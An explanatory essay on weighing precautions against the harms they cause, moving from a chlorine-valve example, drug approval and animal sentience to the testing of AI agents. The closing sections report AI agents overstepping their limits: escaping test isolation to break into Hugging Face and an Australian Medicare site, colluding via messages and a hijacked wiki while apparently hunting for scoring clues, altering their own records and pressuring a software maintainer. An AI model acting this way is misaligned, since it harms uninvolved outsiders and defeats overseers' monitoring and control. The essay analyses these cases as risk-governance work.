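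Some people ignore probabilities below a cut-off to resist the claim that the far future should dominate our decisions, since any one person has only a tiny chance of affecting it. According to a summary of her working paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities protects us from Pascal's mugging but doesn't defeat that claim. One difficulty with a cut-off is that small contributions can add up. If a million people could each lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 100 million, together they could lower it by a full percentage point. But if each of them ignored chances that small, each would conclude that their own contribution wasn't worth making.

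No available rule works in every case, but the firm doesn't need one to decide about the valve. The chance that the valve will save 20 lives is 1.8 percent, far above any cut-off seriously proposed, and the estimate rests on evidence about hoses and tanks. No such evidence supports the story about 8 billion deaths. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that when probabilities are minute and the stakes vast, people naturally start to doubt their evidence and their own reasoning. Those doubts are a good reason to look for a mechanism before putting a number on the danger. They also apply in both directions. If a firm takes seriously a 1 in 200 billion chance that leaving out a valve will destroy humanity, it has no more reason to dismiss the same chance that fitting one will do so.

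## Count the people whom the precaution itself harms

The chlorine firm's valve could realistically kill people. Suppose the firm supplies a waterworks, which uses the chlorine to disinfect drinking water. A detector closes the valve when it senses gas, but it sometimes reacts when nothing has leaked. Each false shutdown interrupts the chlorine supply and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody dies from drinking the water. The people who drink it may live in another town, and they have no more say over the valve than the residents have over the tank.

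The valve prevents 0.36 deaths over 20 years and each false shutdown causes 0.001, so the valve causes more deaths than it prevents if there are more than 360 false shutdowns in that time, or 18 a year. Slightly fewer are enough to make it not worth its price, because at 5 million per life, each false shutdown adds 5,000 in expected harm to the original price of 200,000.

| False shutdowns per year | Deaths caused over 20 years | Lives saved overall | Net benefit after paying for the valve |
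|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 1.6 million |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 1.1 million |
| 16 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 18 | 0.36 | 0 | −200,000 |
| 25 | 0.5 | −0.14 | −900,000 |

A disproportion factor doesn't change the number of shutdowns at which the valve starts to kill more people than it saves. The factor makes the firm spend more of its own money on people who haven't agreed to a risk, and the people who drink the water haven't agreed either, so the factor should cover them too. If the firm applied a factor of 10 only to the residents' lives, it could keep a valve that killed almost ten people for each resident it saved.

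Managers may also make the opposite mistake. Omission bias could lead them to worry too much about deaths that the valve causes and too little about deaths in a leak, because causing a death can seem worse than failing to prevent one.

### Where the displaced risk goes

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, two American scholars of risk regulation, call the danger that a decision-maker wants to reduce the "target risk", and any danger that the remedy creates a "countervailing risk". In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), they sorted countervailing risks by whether they are the same kind of danger as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people. The chlorine store offers an example of each.

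| | Same kind of danger | Different kind of danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Same people** | Workers trust the valve and inspect the hoses less often | The residents' own drinking water goes untreated |
| **Other people** | A smaller tank needs more deliveries, which endanger people along the route | Another town's drinking water goes untreated |

Decision-makers easily overlook the bottom row, because the consultant studies the plant and the inspector is responsible for the people near it. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* points out that the usual case for cautious risk estimates assumes society can remove a hazard without creating significant new ones.

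The risks a precaution creates often fall on people who are already frail. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the Japanese authorities moved patients out of nearby hospitals and nursing homes. Tanigawa and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2012 that more than 50 of them died during the move or soon afterwards, probably from cold, dehydration and the worsening of their illnesses. The radiation caused no immediate deaths. Its main danger was cancer many years later, which matters least to very old people, and these patients were also the least able to survive a long journey without medical care. The same evacuation order covered them and healthy families with small children, even though their risks were different.

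People who choose a precaution can't always predict whom it will harm. Before carmakers introduced airbags widely around 1990, engineers tested them with dummies of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the bags still injured a considerable number of people, most of them slightly, until engineers studied real crashes and changed the design. The American road safety regulator attributed more than 290 deaths to airbags by 2008, including those of many children. Airbags saved far more people than that, but the children's parents would reasonably ask how soon anyone had looked for the problem.

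Sometimes a better precaution removes most of the conflict. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe an American dispute in the late 1970s about nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham. Nitrites can form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal kind of food poisoning. In 1978 regulators let producers keep using nitrites but required them to use less and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the suspect substances. The chlorine firm could similarly pay for the waterworks to keep a few days' reserve, although that would put another tank of chlorine near somebody's home.

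### Alarms that nobody believes

False shutdowns also make people less likely to respond to a real leak. A release happens once in 1,000 years on average, so if the detector gives 18 false alarms a year, it gives about 18,000 for every real one. An operator who assumes that an alarm is false will almost certainly be right, and may eventually disconnect the detector to keep the waterworks supplied. The firm would then have paid for a valve that protects nobody, much as the firm at Festus did.

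Hospital alarms meant to protect patients can also put them at risk. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded the alarms from patient monitors in five American intensive care units for a month and counted an average of 187 a day at each bed. They checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89 percent of them false. Nurses can't respond to every alarm, so they have to ignore some or turn down the volume, and a patient in real trouble may wait longer for help.

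A less sensitive detector can therefore save more lives. Suppose the firm's detector would cause 20 false shutdowns a year. If the valve closed only when two detectors agreed, there might be one a year, but the valve would respond too late to some real leaks and prevent only 0.3 deaths. Overall, it would save 0.28 lives, whereas the more sensitive arrangement would lose 0.04. Similarly, putting a warning label on every product in a shop, however slight the danger, doesn't help customers find the few that could seriously hurt them.

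### The precautionary principle

Many health and environmental laws contain a rule called the precautionary principle. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The government may still have other reasons not to act. By the same reasoning, the chlorine firm couldn't refuse the valve just because its consultant was unsure of the figures, but it could still refuse if the valve cost too much or killed too many people.

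Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require more. Under the World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations adopted in 1982, an activity should not proceed if people don't fully understand its potential harms. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners wrote in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* defends the precautionary principle. It attributes much of the opposition to businesses that want to avoid short-term costs, and to scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that something is harmful. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a better argument in *Laws of Fear* (2005), which is that the strong versions of the principle forbid everything, including doing nothing. The firm can't prove that the store is safe without a valve, that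 the valve is safe for the people who drink the water, or that those people would be safe if the store closed. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they concentrate on the danger that comes most easily to mind and overlook the dangers of avoiding it. He accepts the weak version, which he considers true but not very informative.

The philosopher Martin Peterson tried to prove something similar in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He took the principle to mean that, when the possible fatal outcomes are equally bad, we should always prefer the option less likely to lead to one. He showed that no decision rule can combine this with a few conditions he considers reasonable. The crucial condition is that a small enough change in the chance of a fatal outcome can be balanced by a change in the chances of ordinary good and bad outcomes. Peterson's version of the principle rules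 out such balancing, so the proof will not persuade anyone who gives safety absolute priority. But hardly anyone does, since even driving to see a friend slightly raises the chance of a death. Peterson still thinks precautions are often justified, though not by this principle.

Two repairs are meant to keep the principle while avoiding these objections. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner limits it to cases where Rawls's rule of making the worst outcome as good as possible seems sensible. The decision-maker must have no reliable probabilities, care little about what she could gain by taking the risk, and face possible outcomes that she could not accept if she took it. Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic, which excludes stories like the one about a leak that kills 8 billion people.

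Gardiner's principle doesn't forbid everything, but it often gives no answer. It doesn't apply to the valve, because the firm has a reasonable estimate of the probabilities. It also gives no answer when both options could end in disaster, the case that worries Sunstein most.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel asks decision-makers to adjust the principle to each case. They choose how serious a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it must be, before they act. They then check that the same standard doesn't also forbid the precaution, and prefer the cheapest precaution that passes. If the firm acts on any danger backed by a plausible mechanism, this standard recommends the valve because of leaks and forbids it because of false shutdowns. If the firm acts only on dangers expected to cause more than 0.2 deaths over 20 years, the standard recommends the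 valve and doesn't forbid it, because the firm expects leaks to cause 0.4 deaths in that time and false shutdowns, at five a year, to cause only 0.1.

However, when the firm has figures, Daniel Steel's method does little more than pick the larger harm, because the firm could nearly always find a cut-off between the two. The method is more useful when the firm can only say which danger has better evidence. It then prevents a common kind of cheating, which is to accept a rumour as grounds for a precaution but demand proof that the precaution hurts anyone.

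### How often are alarms false?

Critics of the precautionary principle say that it leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tested this claim in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, and Hansen and Tickner returned to it for the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted against the suspected danger and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the danger wasn't real.

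| How Hansen and Tickner classified the case | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unclear | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution would create another danger | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

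The other three genuine cases were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

Hansen and Tickner's figures show that critics have called many real dangers imaginary. They don't show that 4 in 88 precautions are needless, because the 88 cases are a collection of complaints, and nobody knows how many precautions regulators took in total. Hansen and Tickner also claim that missed dangers are more common than needless precautions, but their figures don't show this either, because other researchers had collected those cases separately, by looking for missed dangers.

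The definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because it is difficult to establish that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not causing it. Of the settled cases, 28 were real dangers and four were false alarms, so one in eight was false. If regulators had acted in all 32 unclear cases and none of those dangers turned out to be real, false alarms would make up more than half of the 64 cases.

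In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that the researchers had used "questionable criteria" to label very uncertain risks as real. His objection fits at least one entry on the list of real dangers, the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which American regulators regard as safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but doubt that this would change the overall findings.

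For the chlorine firm, the review's most important gap is that it leaves out precautions that do more harm than good against a real danger. It would never count the valve as a false alarm, even with 25 false shutdowns a year, because chlorine does kill people. It also leaves out precautions that private citizens take. After a small study in 1998 suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, many British parents refused the vaccine, which left their own and other people's children less protected against measles. The review doesn't count this case because no government restricted the vaccine.

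The 1976 swine flu case shows why a needless precaution isn't always a mistake. In January, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Officials stopped the programme after about 40 million Americans had received the vaccine, because of reports that the vaccine could cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came, but by mid-December there were 107 reported cases of the syndrome and six deaths.

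On those early figures, the syndrome affected up to 1 in 100,000 vaccinated people and killed about 6 percent of them. Vaccinating all 200 million Americans might therefore have caused around 110 deaths. The flu pandemic of 1957 killed about 70,000. If the vaccine could have prevented half that many deaths, vaccination would have saved lives on average as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above about 1 in 300. Many experts at the time had good reason to think the chance was higher.

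Instead of vaccinating everyone at once, the government could have made the vaccine and stored it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, as a member of its advisory committee suggested. This would have spared everyone who suffered side effects. The committee barely discussed the idea in open session. According to some accounts, officials rejected it during a break because distribution would take too long. That was a serious objection, since in 1957 the flu had arrived before most of the vaccine reached patients, but the committee should have weighed it openly.

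### Useless drugs and missing drugs

Drug regulators can cause deaths by demanding too little evidence or too much. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) demands too little, patients will take useless drugs and suffer their side effects. If it demands too much, patients will die without a drug that works. Missing a danger is usually called a type II error, and taking a needless precaution a type I error. These labels are reversed for drug approval because a trial tests whether a drug works, not whether it is dangerous. Approving a useless drug is therefore a type I error, and rejecting a good one is a type II error.

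Trials normally give a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing, whatever disease it is meant to treat. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated which standard would harm patients least. They scored the severity of 25 deadly diseases from 0 to 1, using US data on deaths and disability. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They also scored the side effects of medical treatment, at 0.07. For each patient with pancreatic cancer, rejecting a drug that works is therefore about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, rejecting a drug that works is slightly less bad than approving a useless one.

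They then assumed that a new drug has an even chance of working, and calculated the trial size and pass mark that minimise the expected harm. They included harm to volunteers who take a useless drug during the trial and to everyone who has to wait for a good drug while the trial goes on.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9 percent |
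| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6 percent |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6 percent |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8 percent |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3 percent |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2 percent |

The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. On either set of figures, the single standard is much too strict for the deadliest diseases and too lax for some milder ones.

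The exact percentages deserve little trust. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works rises from 50 to 60 percent, the recommended standard loosens from 27.9 to 51.2 percent, partly because the recommended trial is then also smaller. If most new drugs fail, the recommended standard would be much stricter. If only one candidate in ten works and the regulator adopts the 27.9 percent standard anyway, about 72 percent of the drugs it approves will be useless.

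The model also gives every drug the same side effects, although many cancer drugs have far worse ones than the average treatment. And it counts the loss of a working drug as the full severity of the disease, even though it gives the drug only a small effect. For pancreatic cancer, both simplifications make loose standards look better than they are. The argument for different standards for different diseases still holds, because it requires only that a dying patient has less to lose from a useless drug.

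Patients who die waiting are also much harder to identify than patients whom a bad drug kills, a point that critics of delaying superintelligence make too. An official may have to face the victims of a harmful drug in public, but will rarely hear from the people a rejected drug could have saved. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board including patients should estimate how bad each error is, while the FDA keeps the final decision. This would give some say to patients, who now have almost none.

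The FDA is moving slowly in this direction. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports that the agency has offered drug makers guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence to estimate the chance that a drug works. It had published similar guidance for medical devices in 2010. The new guidance is a draft, and the FDA says such documents reflect its current thinking and have no legal force. A commentary, *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), criticizes the first approach in the draft for still setting the standard by the type I error rate. A trial of a pancreatic cancer drug could therefore use Bayesian methods and still apply as strict a standard as before.

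### Animals and machines that might be sentient

Some philosophers think missing a danger is generally worse than raising a false alarm. Shrader-Frechette, in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, accepts science's usual burden of proof for pure science, but not for science that affects people's welfare, where a missed danger can hurt someone. Drug approval is a difficult case for any such general rule, since patients are harmed both when a dangerous drug is approved and when a good one is held back. The claim looks stronger for animals that might be sentient, meaning able to feel pain or pleasure, because protecting an animal that feels nothing only wastes some effort, while boiling a sentient one alive does something terrible to a creature that can't object.

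The British philosopher Jonathan Birch adapted the Rio principle to this question in 2017. He proposed that uncertainty about whether animals are sentient is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious suffering. Under his proposal, good evidence of one credible sign of sentience in one species is enough to protect its whole order, such as the one that contains crabs and lobsters. In one experiment, for example, hermit crabs that received small electric shocks were quicker to abandon a poor shell than a good one, which suggests that they weighed the shock against something they valued. Birch later led a review of such evidence for the British government, which extended its animal welfare law to crabs, lobsters and octopuses in 2022.

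In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch asks for precautions in proportion to the danger, and wants panels of ordinary citizens to judge what is proportionate. Jeff Sebo, an American philosopher, uses a lower threshold. He and Robert Long argued in 2023 that we should give at least some moral weight to any being with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sentient, and that some AI systems will probably meet that threshold by 2030.

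Under the threshold rule, cheap protection is easy to defend. Suppose a restaurant boils 10,000 crabs a year and could stun them first for 3,000, or 0.30 each. If there is a 20 percent chance that crabs feel pain, stunning spares an expected 2,000 crabs from suffering, at 1.50 each. Most people who think a crab's pain matters at all would pay that. A ban on using an animal in medical research is harder to justify, because it might delay a treatment for patients who also have no say in the decision.

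Some proposed protections for AI systems could create new dangers for people. In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) argues that uncertainty about machine consciousness is one reason to give advanced AI systems a limited legal status, through companies that humans ultimately control. Brensing belongs to a project that campaigns for AI rights, and he cites a critic, Lynn LoPucki, who warned that companies run by algorithms could help people evade responsibility and hide crimes. A company with few assets can already avoid paying for the harm it does, and this arrangement could make that problem worse, leaving the people harmed to bear the risk of a precaution meant to benefit the AI.

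Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, question how anyone decides that one error is worse. They examine the opposite policy to Birch's, in which companies and regulators warn users against seeing feelings or a relationship in an AI system. These institutions worry that users will become dependent or deluded. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that such harm is real, but argue that the institutions hardly consider the harm of wrongly dismissing a user's experience. Some autistic users find it easier to think in long conversations with an AI system, and some people in crisis have nobody else to talk to. If such users lose access, or keep quiet for fear of ridicule, the institutions leave that loss out of the comparison. Bye and Kuhlmann call the supposed asymmetry between the two errors "an artefact of which costs the frame was designed to count". They take no position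 on whether AI systems are sentient.

They show that the official list of costs is incomplete, but they don't measure the missing ones, so the policy they criticise might still be right. They also note that scientists long denied that animals had feelings and later had to revise that view. This history is a good reason to distrust confident denials, but it leaves out mistakes in the other direction, such as when people in the 1960s credited ELIZA, a very simple chat program, with understanding them.

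The same objection applies to the argument for protecting beings that might be sentient. That argument looks overwhelming if protection requires only money or inconvenience. Stunning crabs before killing them is still justified after we count everyone who pays for it. A rule against altering or shutting down any AI system that might be sentient would be much harder to defend, because if such a system became dangerous, the rule could lead to the deaths of people who had never agreed to protect it.

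## Apply the method to the testing and release of AI systems

It is uncertain whether AI systems can suffer, but in 2026 several AI agents caused trouble for uninvolved people and organisations by going beyond their tasks and getting into computers that belonged to somebody else. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. AI companies set agents practice tasks during training and test them before release.

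The damage was to data, security and working time, not to lives, but the roles are the same as at the chlorine store. The company that decided how carefully to contain its agents stood to gain from the results, while outsiders who had never heard of the test bore much of the risk.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face stores AI models and datasets for other people. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack software. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that such tests help OpenAI decide which safeguards a model needs, and that it therefore ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. The tests were themselves a precaution, and like the chlorine firm's valve, they endangered people elsewhere. Agents that should have stayed offline reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's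 systems from 11 to 13 July.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, they obtained a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of code. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company.

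OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the tests, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared service, OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed testing on 7 July.

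Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's help. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and told Hugging Face.

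The alert that led OpenAI to discover the truth came on 19 July, when agents were attacking its own systems. This shows how decision-makers can fail to notice a danger until it threatens them too. It doesn't prove that OpenAI cared less about outsiders, because a company can monitor its own network more easily than someone else's.

OpenAI ran these tests without a monitor that reads the reasoning an agent writes down as it works, a precaution it already used on many training runs and on most of the agents that wrote code for its staff. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though this is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the test. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they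 can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### The Medicare portal and other cases

On 19 June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

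Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails released to the Australian parliament in November, reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of old test and training runs. It didn't tell Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first read the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

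OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he explained that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to contact. He said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time and raises an alarm if they use the internet in a way they shouldn't, which had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that at least five Australian government sites were involved and that OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations worldwide.

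Anthropic had similar failures. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude models had breached three organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly, some of them as early as April. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had since reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government site.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Three organisations |
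|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decided** | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| **Who was exposed** | Hugging Face, its users and a Modal customer | Services Australia and the people whose data it holds | The three organisations |
| **When they or the public heard** | 20 July, nine days after the break-in began | 10 September, 83 days after the breach | Anthropic announced the breaches on 30 July |
| **What was missing** | Monitoring of the tests, and a decision to stop them | An alarm for unexpected use of the internet | A correctly configured test |

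In another case, an agent being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute pressured the person who maintains a program that other people use. The Institute is a government body that doesn't sell models, so commercial motives can't explain every such case.

None of these companies could have asked the outsiders for consent, because nobody knew beforehand whom the agents would reach, but they could have promptly told those affected what had happened. A victim that knows about a break-in can change passwords, check what is missing and warn its users. OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki to leave messages for one another. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) shows that the company acknowledged this only after Reuters had reported it.

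Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days for the most serious ones. But the report goes to a regulator, so victims might still not be told. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure. The Australian government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

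### A test that might escape

OpenAI hasn't published what monitoring its tests would have cost, so we can't work out whether that precaution passed the threshold. An invented example shows how the incentives work. Suppose a developer can isolate a test properly for 20,000. Without isolation, there is a 1 percent chance that an agent escapes and costs outsiders 5 million. The developer expects to bear a fifth of that loss, through compensation and damage to its reputation.

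At a 1 percent chance of escape, the expected loss is 50,000 (1 percent of 5 million), so isolation is worth its cost of 20,000. The same is true at any chance above 0.4 percent (20,000 / 5 million). But the developer would lose only 1 million, so isolation is worth the cost to the developer only if the chance is above 2 percent. At 1 percent, a developer that considers only its own money skips the precaution.

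| | One test | 100 tests a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of isolation | 20,000 | 2 million |
| Expected loss without it | 50,000 | 5 million |
| Part of that loss the developer bears | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Chance of at least one escape | 1 percent | 63 percent |

The second column describes a developer that expects about one escape a year but doesn't isolate its tests, because isolation would cost more than the fifth of the damage it has to pay for. It would isolate them if one shared system could cover all 100 tests for less than 1 million, or if it had to pay for at least two-fifths of the damage.

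Even where courts award full damages, a developer might pay for only a fifth of the break-ins its systems commit, if victims can trace only one in five. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it, and Services Australia didn't know that anything had happened. Late disclosure therefore reduces the share of the damage the developer pays for, as well as leaving victims unprotected.

The example so far assumes that isolation always works. OpenAI ran its tests in an isolated environment, but the agents found ways out that nobody had known about. Isolation is still worth 20,000 if it stops more than two in five escapes. If it stops nine in ten, the remaining expected loss is 5,000 a test, and a developer should spend up to that much on a monitor that would catch the rest. If a more capable model gets past the isolation half the time, the same monitor is worth up to 25,000.

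The 1 percent is the least reliable number in the example. A long record of safe tests with weaker models is weak evidence about a new model that is better at escaping. The developer can avoid some of this difficulty by asking only whether the chance is plausibly above 0.4 percent. If the disproportion factor is set at 3 because the outsiders haven't agreed to the risk, the developer would have to spend up to 150,000 to isolate each test.

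### Who is exposed and who is responsible

Experts on AI see the same separation of roles across the industry. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, answering anonymously over several rounds and reading one another's reasons, with the chance to revise their answers. They judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

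In this study, responsibility covers who can reduce a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. Saeri and colleagues call the mismatch a form of moral hazard, the economists' term for taking more risk because somebody else will bear the loss. They point out that engineering has always had this problem, since the public suffers when a bridge falls. But engineers work under licences, codes and inspections that AI companies mostly lack.

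The study's expert panel also estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion. The average estimate was above 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. These averages summarise opinions, not measured frequencies, and a financial loss of $100 billion is much less severe than a million deaths. Because the panel consisted of experts, its estimates also don't show how much risk users and the public would accept.

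### Harm that the developer may not trade

Developers who choose how to weigh other people's losses have an interest in weighing them lightly. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose a method that limits this, called "risk-adjusted deployment efficiency". It takes the value an AI system delivers to the people it serves and subtracts the costs of running the system, having humans check its work and fixing its mistakes. The cost of a mistake includes the damage to everyone affected, even if the developer will never have to pay for it.

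If damage falls on people who didn't accept the risk, or if nobody can put a defensible price on it, the developer must leave it out of this sum and keep its probability below a fixed limit, however much users would benefit. The limit must hold for each affected group separately, so that a system can't pass on average while often failing speakers of one language.

In the invented example, a regulator might limit the risk from each test to 1 in 1,000. That limit would rule out a test without isolation, which has a risk of 1 in 100, even if isolation cost 10 million. With isolation that stops nine escapes in ten, the test would just meet the limit.

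Once the developer has met the limit, though, RADE gives it no reason to reduce the risk further, because the calculation leaves out the remaining harm. The developer could refuse a monitor costing 100 that would prevent an expected loss of 5,000. British safety regulators avoid this by combining an upper limit with a duty to reduce the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and RADE needs a similar duty. Abbas and colleagues present a conceptual proposal for systems already in use and haven't tested it on a real one.

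They also say that the developer shouldn't set the limits alone. Regulators, independent reviewers or the communities at risk could set them, and the developer should at least publish its figures and the reasons for them.

### A failure rate chosen in public

Levy and Perl (2026) explain in *Bounding the Black Box* how a public authority could set such a limit. They observe that the EU's AI Act and its counterparts elsewhere require developers to control risk without giving a number for how much is acceptable. In aviation, by contrast, a system that an aircraft needs to fly safely may fail at most once in a billion hours.

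Under their proposal, the authority publicly sets an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies before anyone tests the system. People affected can challenge the figure. Engineers then feed the system many slightly altered inputs and calculate an upper limit on its true failure rate. The system passes only if that limit is no higher than the acceptable rate. Keeping the two steps apart stops a developer from looking at its results and then deciding they are good enough.

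It is hard to prove that failures are very rare. To be 99 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a tester needs about 4,600 independent trials without a failure. Levy and Perl illustrate their method with a car's automatic braking system and a failure rate of one in a billion. A tester using the formula they recommend for sample size would then need more than two billion billion samples. Their method also assumes that certain scores produced by the system follow a bell curve, and they accept that it gives no formal guarantee otherwise.

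The method suits a braking system much better than an agent. A certificate covers only the conditions the authority listed and excludes deliberate attacks. The agents in OpenAI's tests did harm by getting into situations nobody had listed. But the first step would still be useful without the second. If OpenAI had been required to state publicly how often its tests might break into a stranger's computer, it would have had to consider the question before July.

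### Making developers pay

Liability, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to set a failure rate in advance. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts hold developers strictly liable for harm caused by advanced AI systems. Strict liability suits a new technology because a victim can't easily prove which precaution a careful company would have taken. If every incident came to court, strict liability would raise the developer's share of the loss from a fifth to the whole, and isolating the test would save the developer money.

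Ordinary damages still can't deter a disaster so large that it would bankrupt the developer or leave no working courts. Weil proposes charging for that danger in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose a fault in a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of 100 billion, which the developer could never pay, and a 1 in 100 chance of first causing a minor accident. The expected loss from the disaster is 10 million. If the court adds 1 billion to the damages for the minor accident, the developer's expected payment is also 10 million, so it has reason to correct the fault. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance so that they could pay such damages.

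Courts would find the proposal hard to apply. Judges would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that hasn't happened. American law also normally reserves punitive damages for conduct much worse than an accident and limits how far they may exceed the actual loss. The method also fails if the disaster comes without a minor accident first. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", which makes it the kind of case Weil has in mind. But liability would have no effect unless the victim sued, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

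### Outside auditors

All these rules depend on somebody knowing what happened inside the company. After the break-in, OpenAI let Wijk and Cotra of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine its agents' behaviour. They spent six days on site, took no payment and received over a thousand complete transcripts. Their report includes unflattering details, such as the fact that agents altered parts of their own records.

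The investigation's terms were narrow, however. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the scope and terms of the investigation, although Wijk and colleagues say the report notes every important removal. They didn't examine how OpenAI had responded or what it planned to change. So outsiders could check what the agents did in July, but only OpenAI has described how its staff dealt with the warnings in May and June, the part that concerns the company's own judgment.

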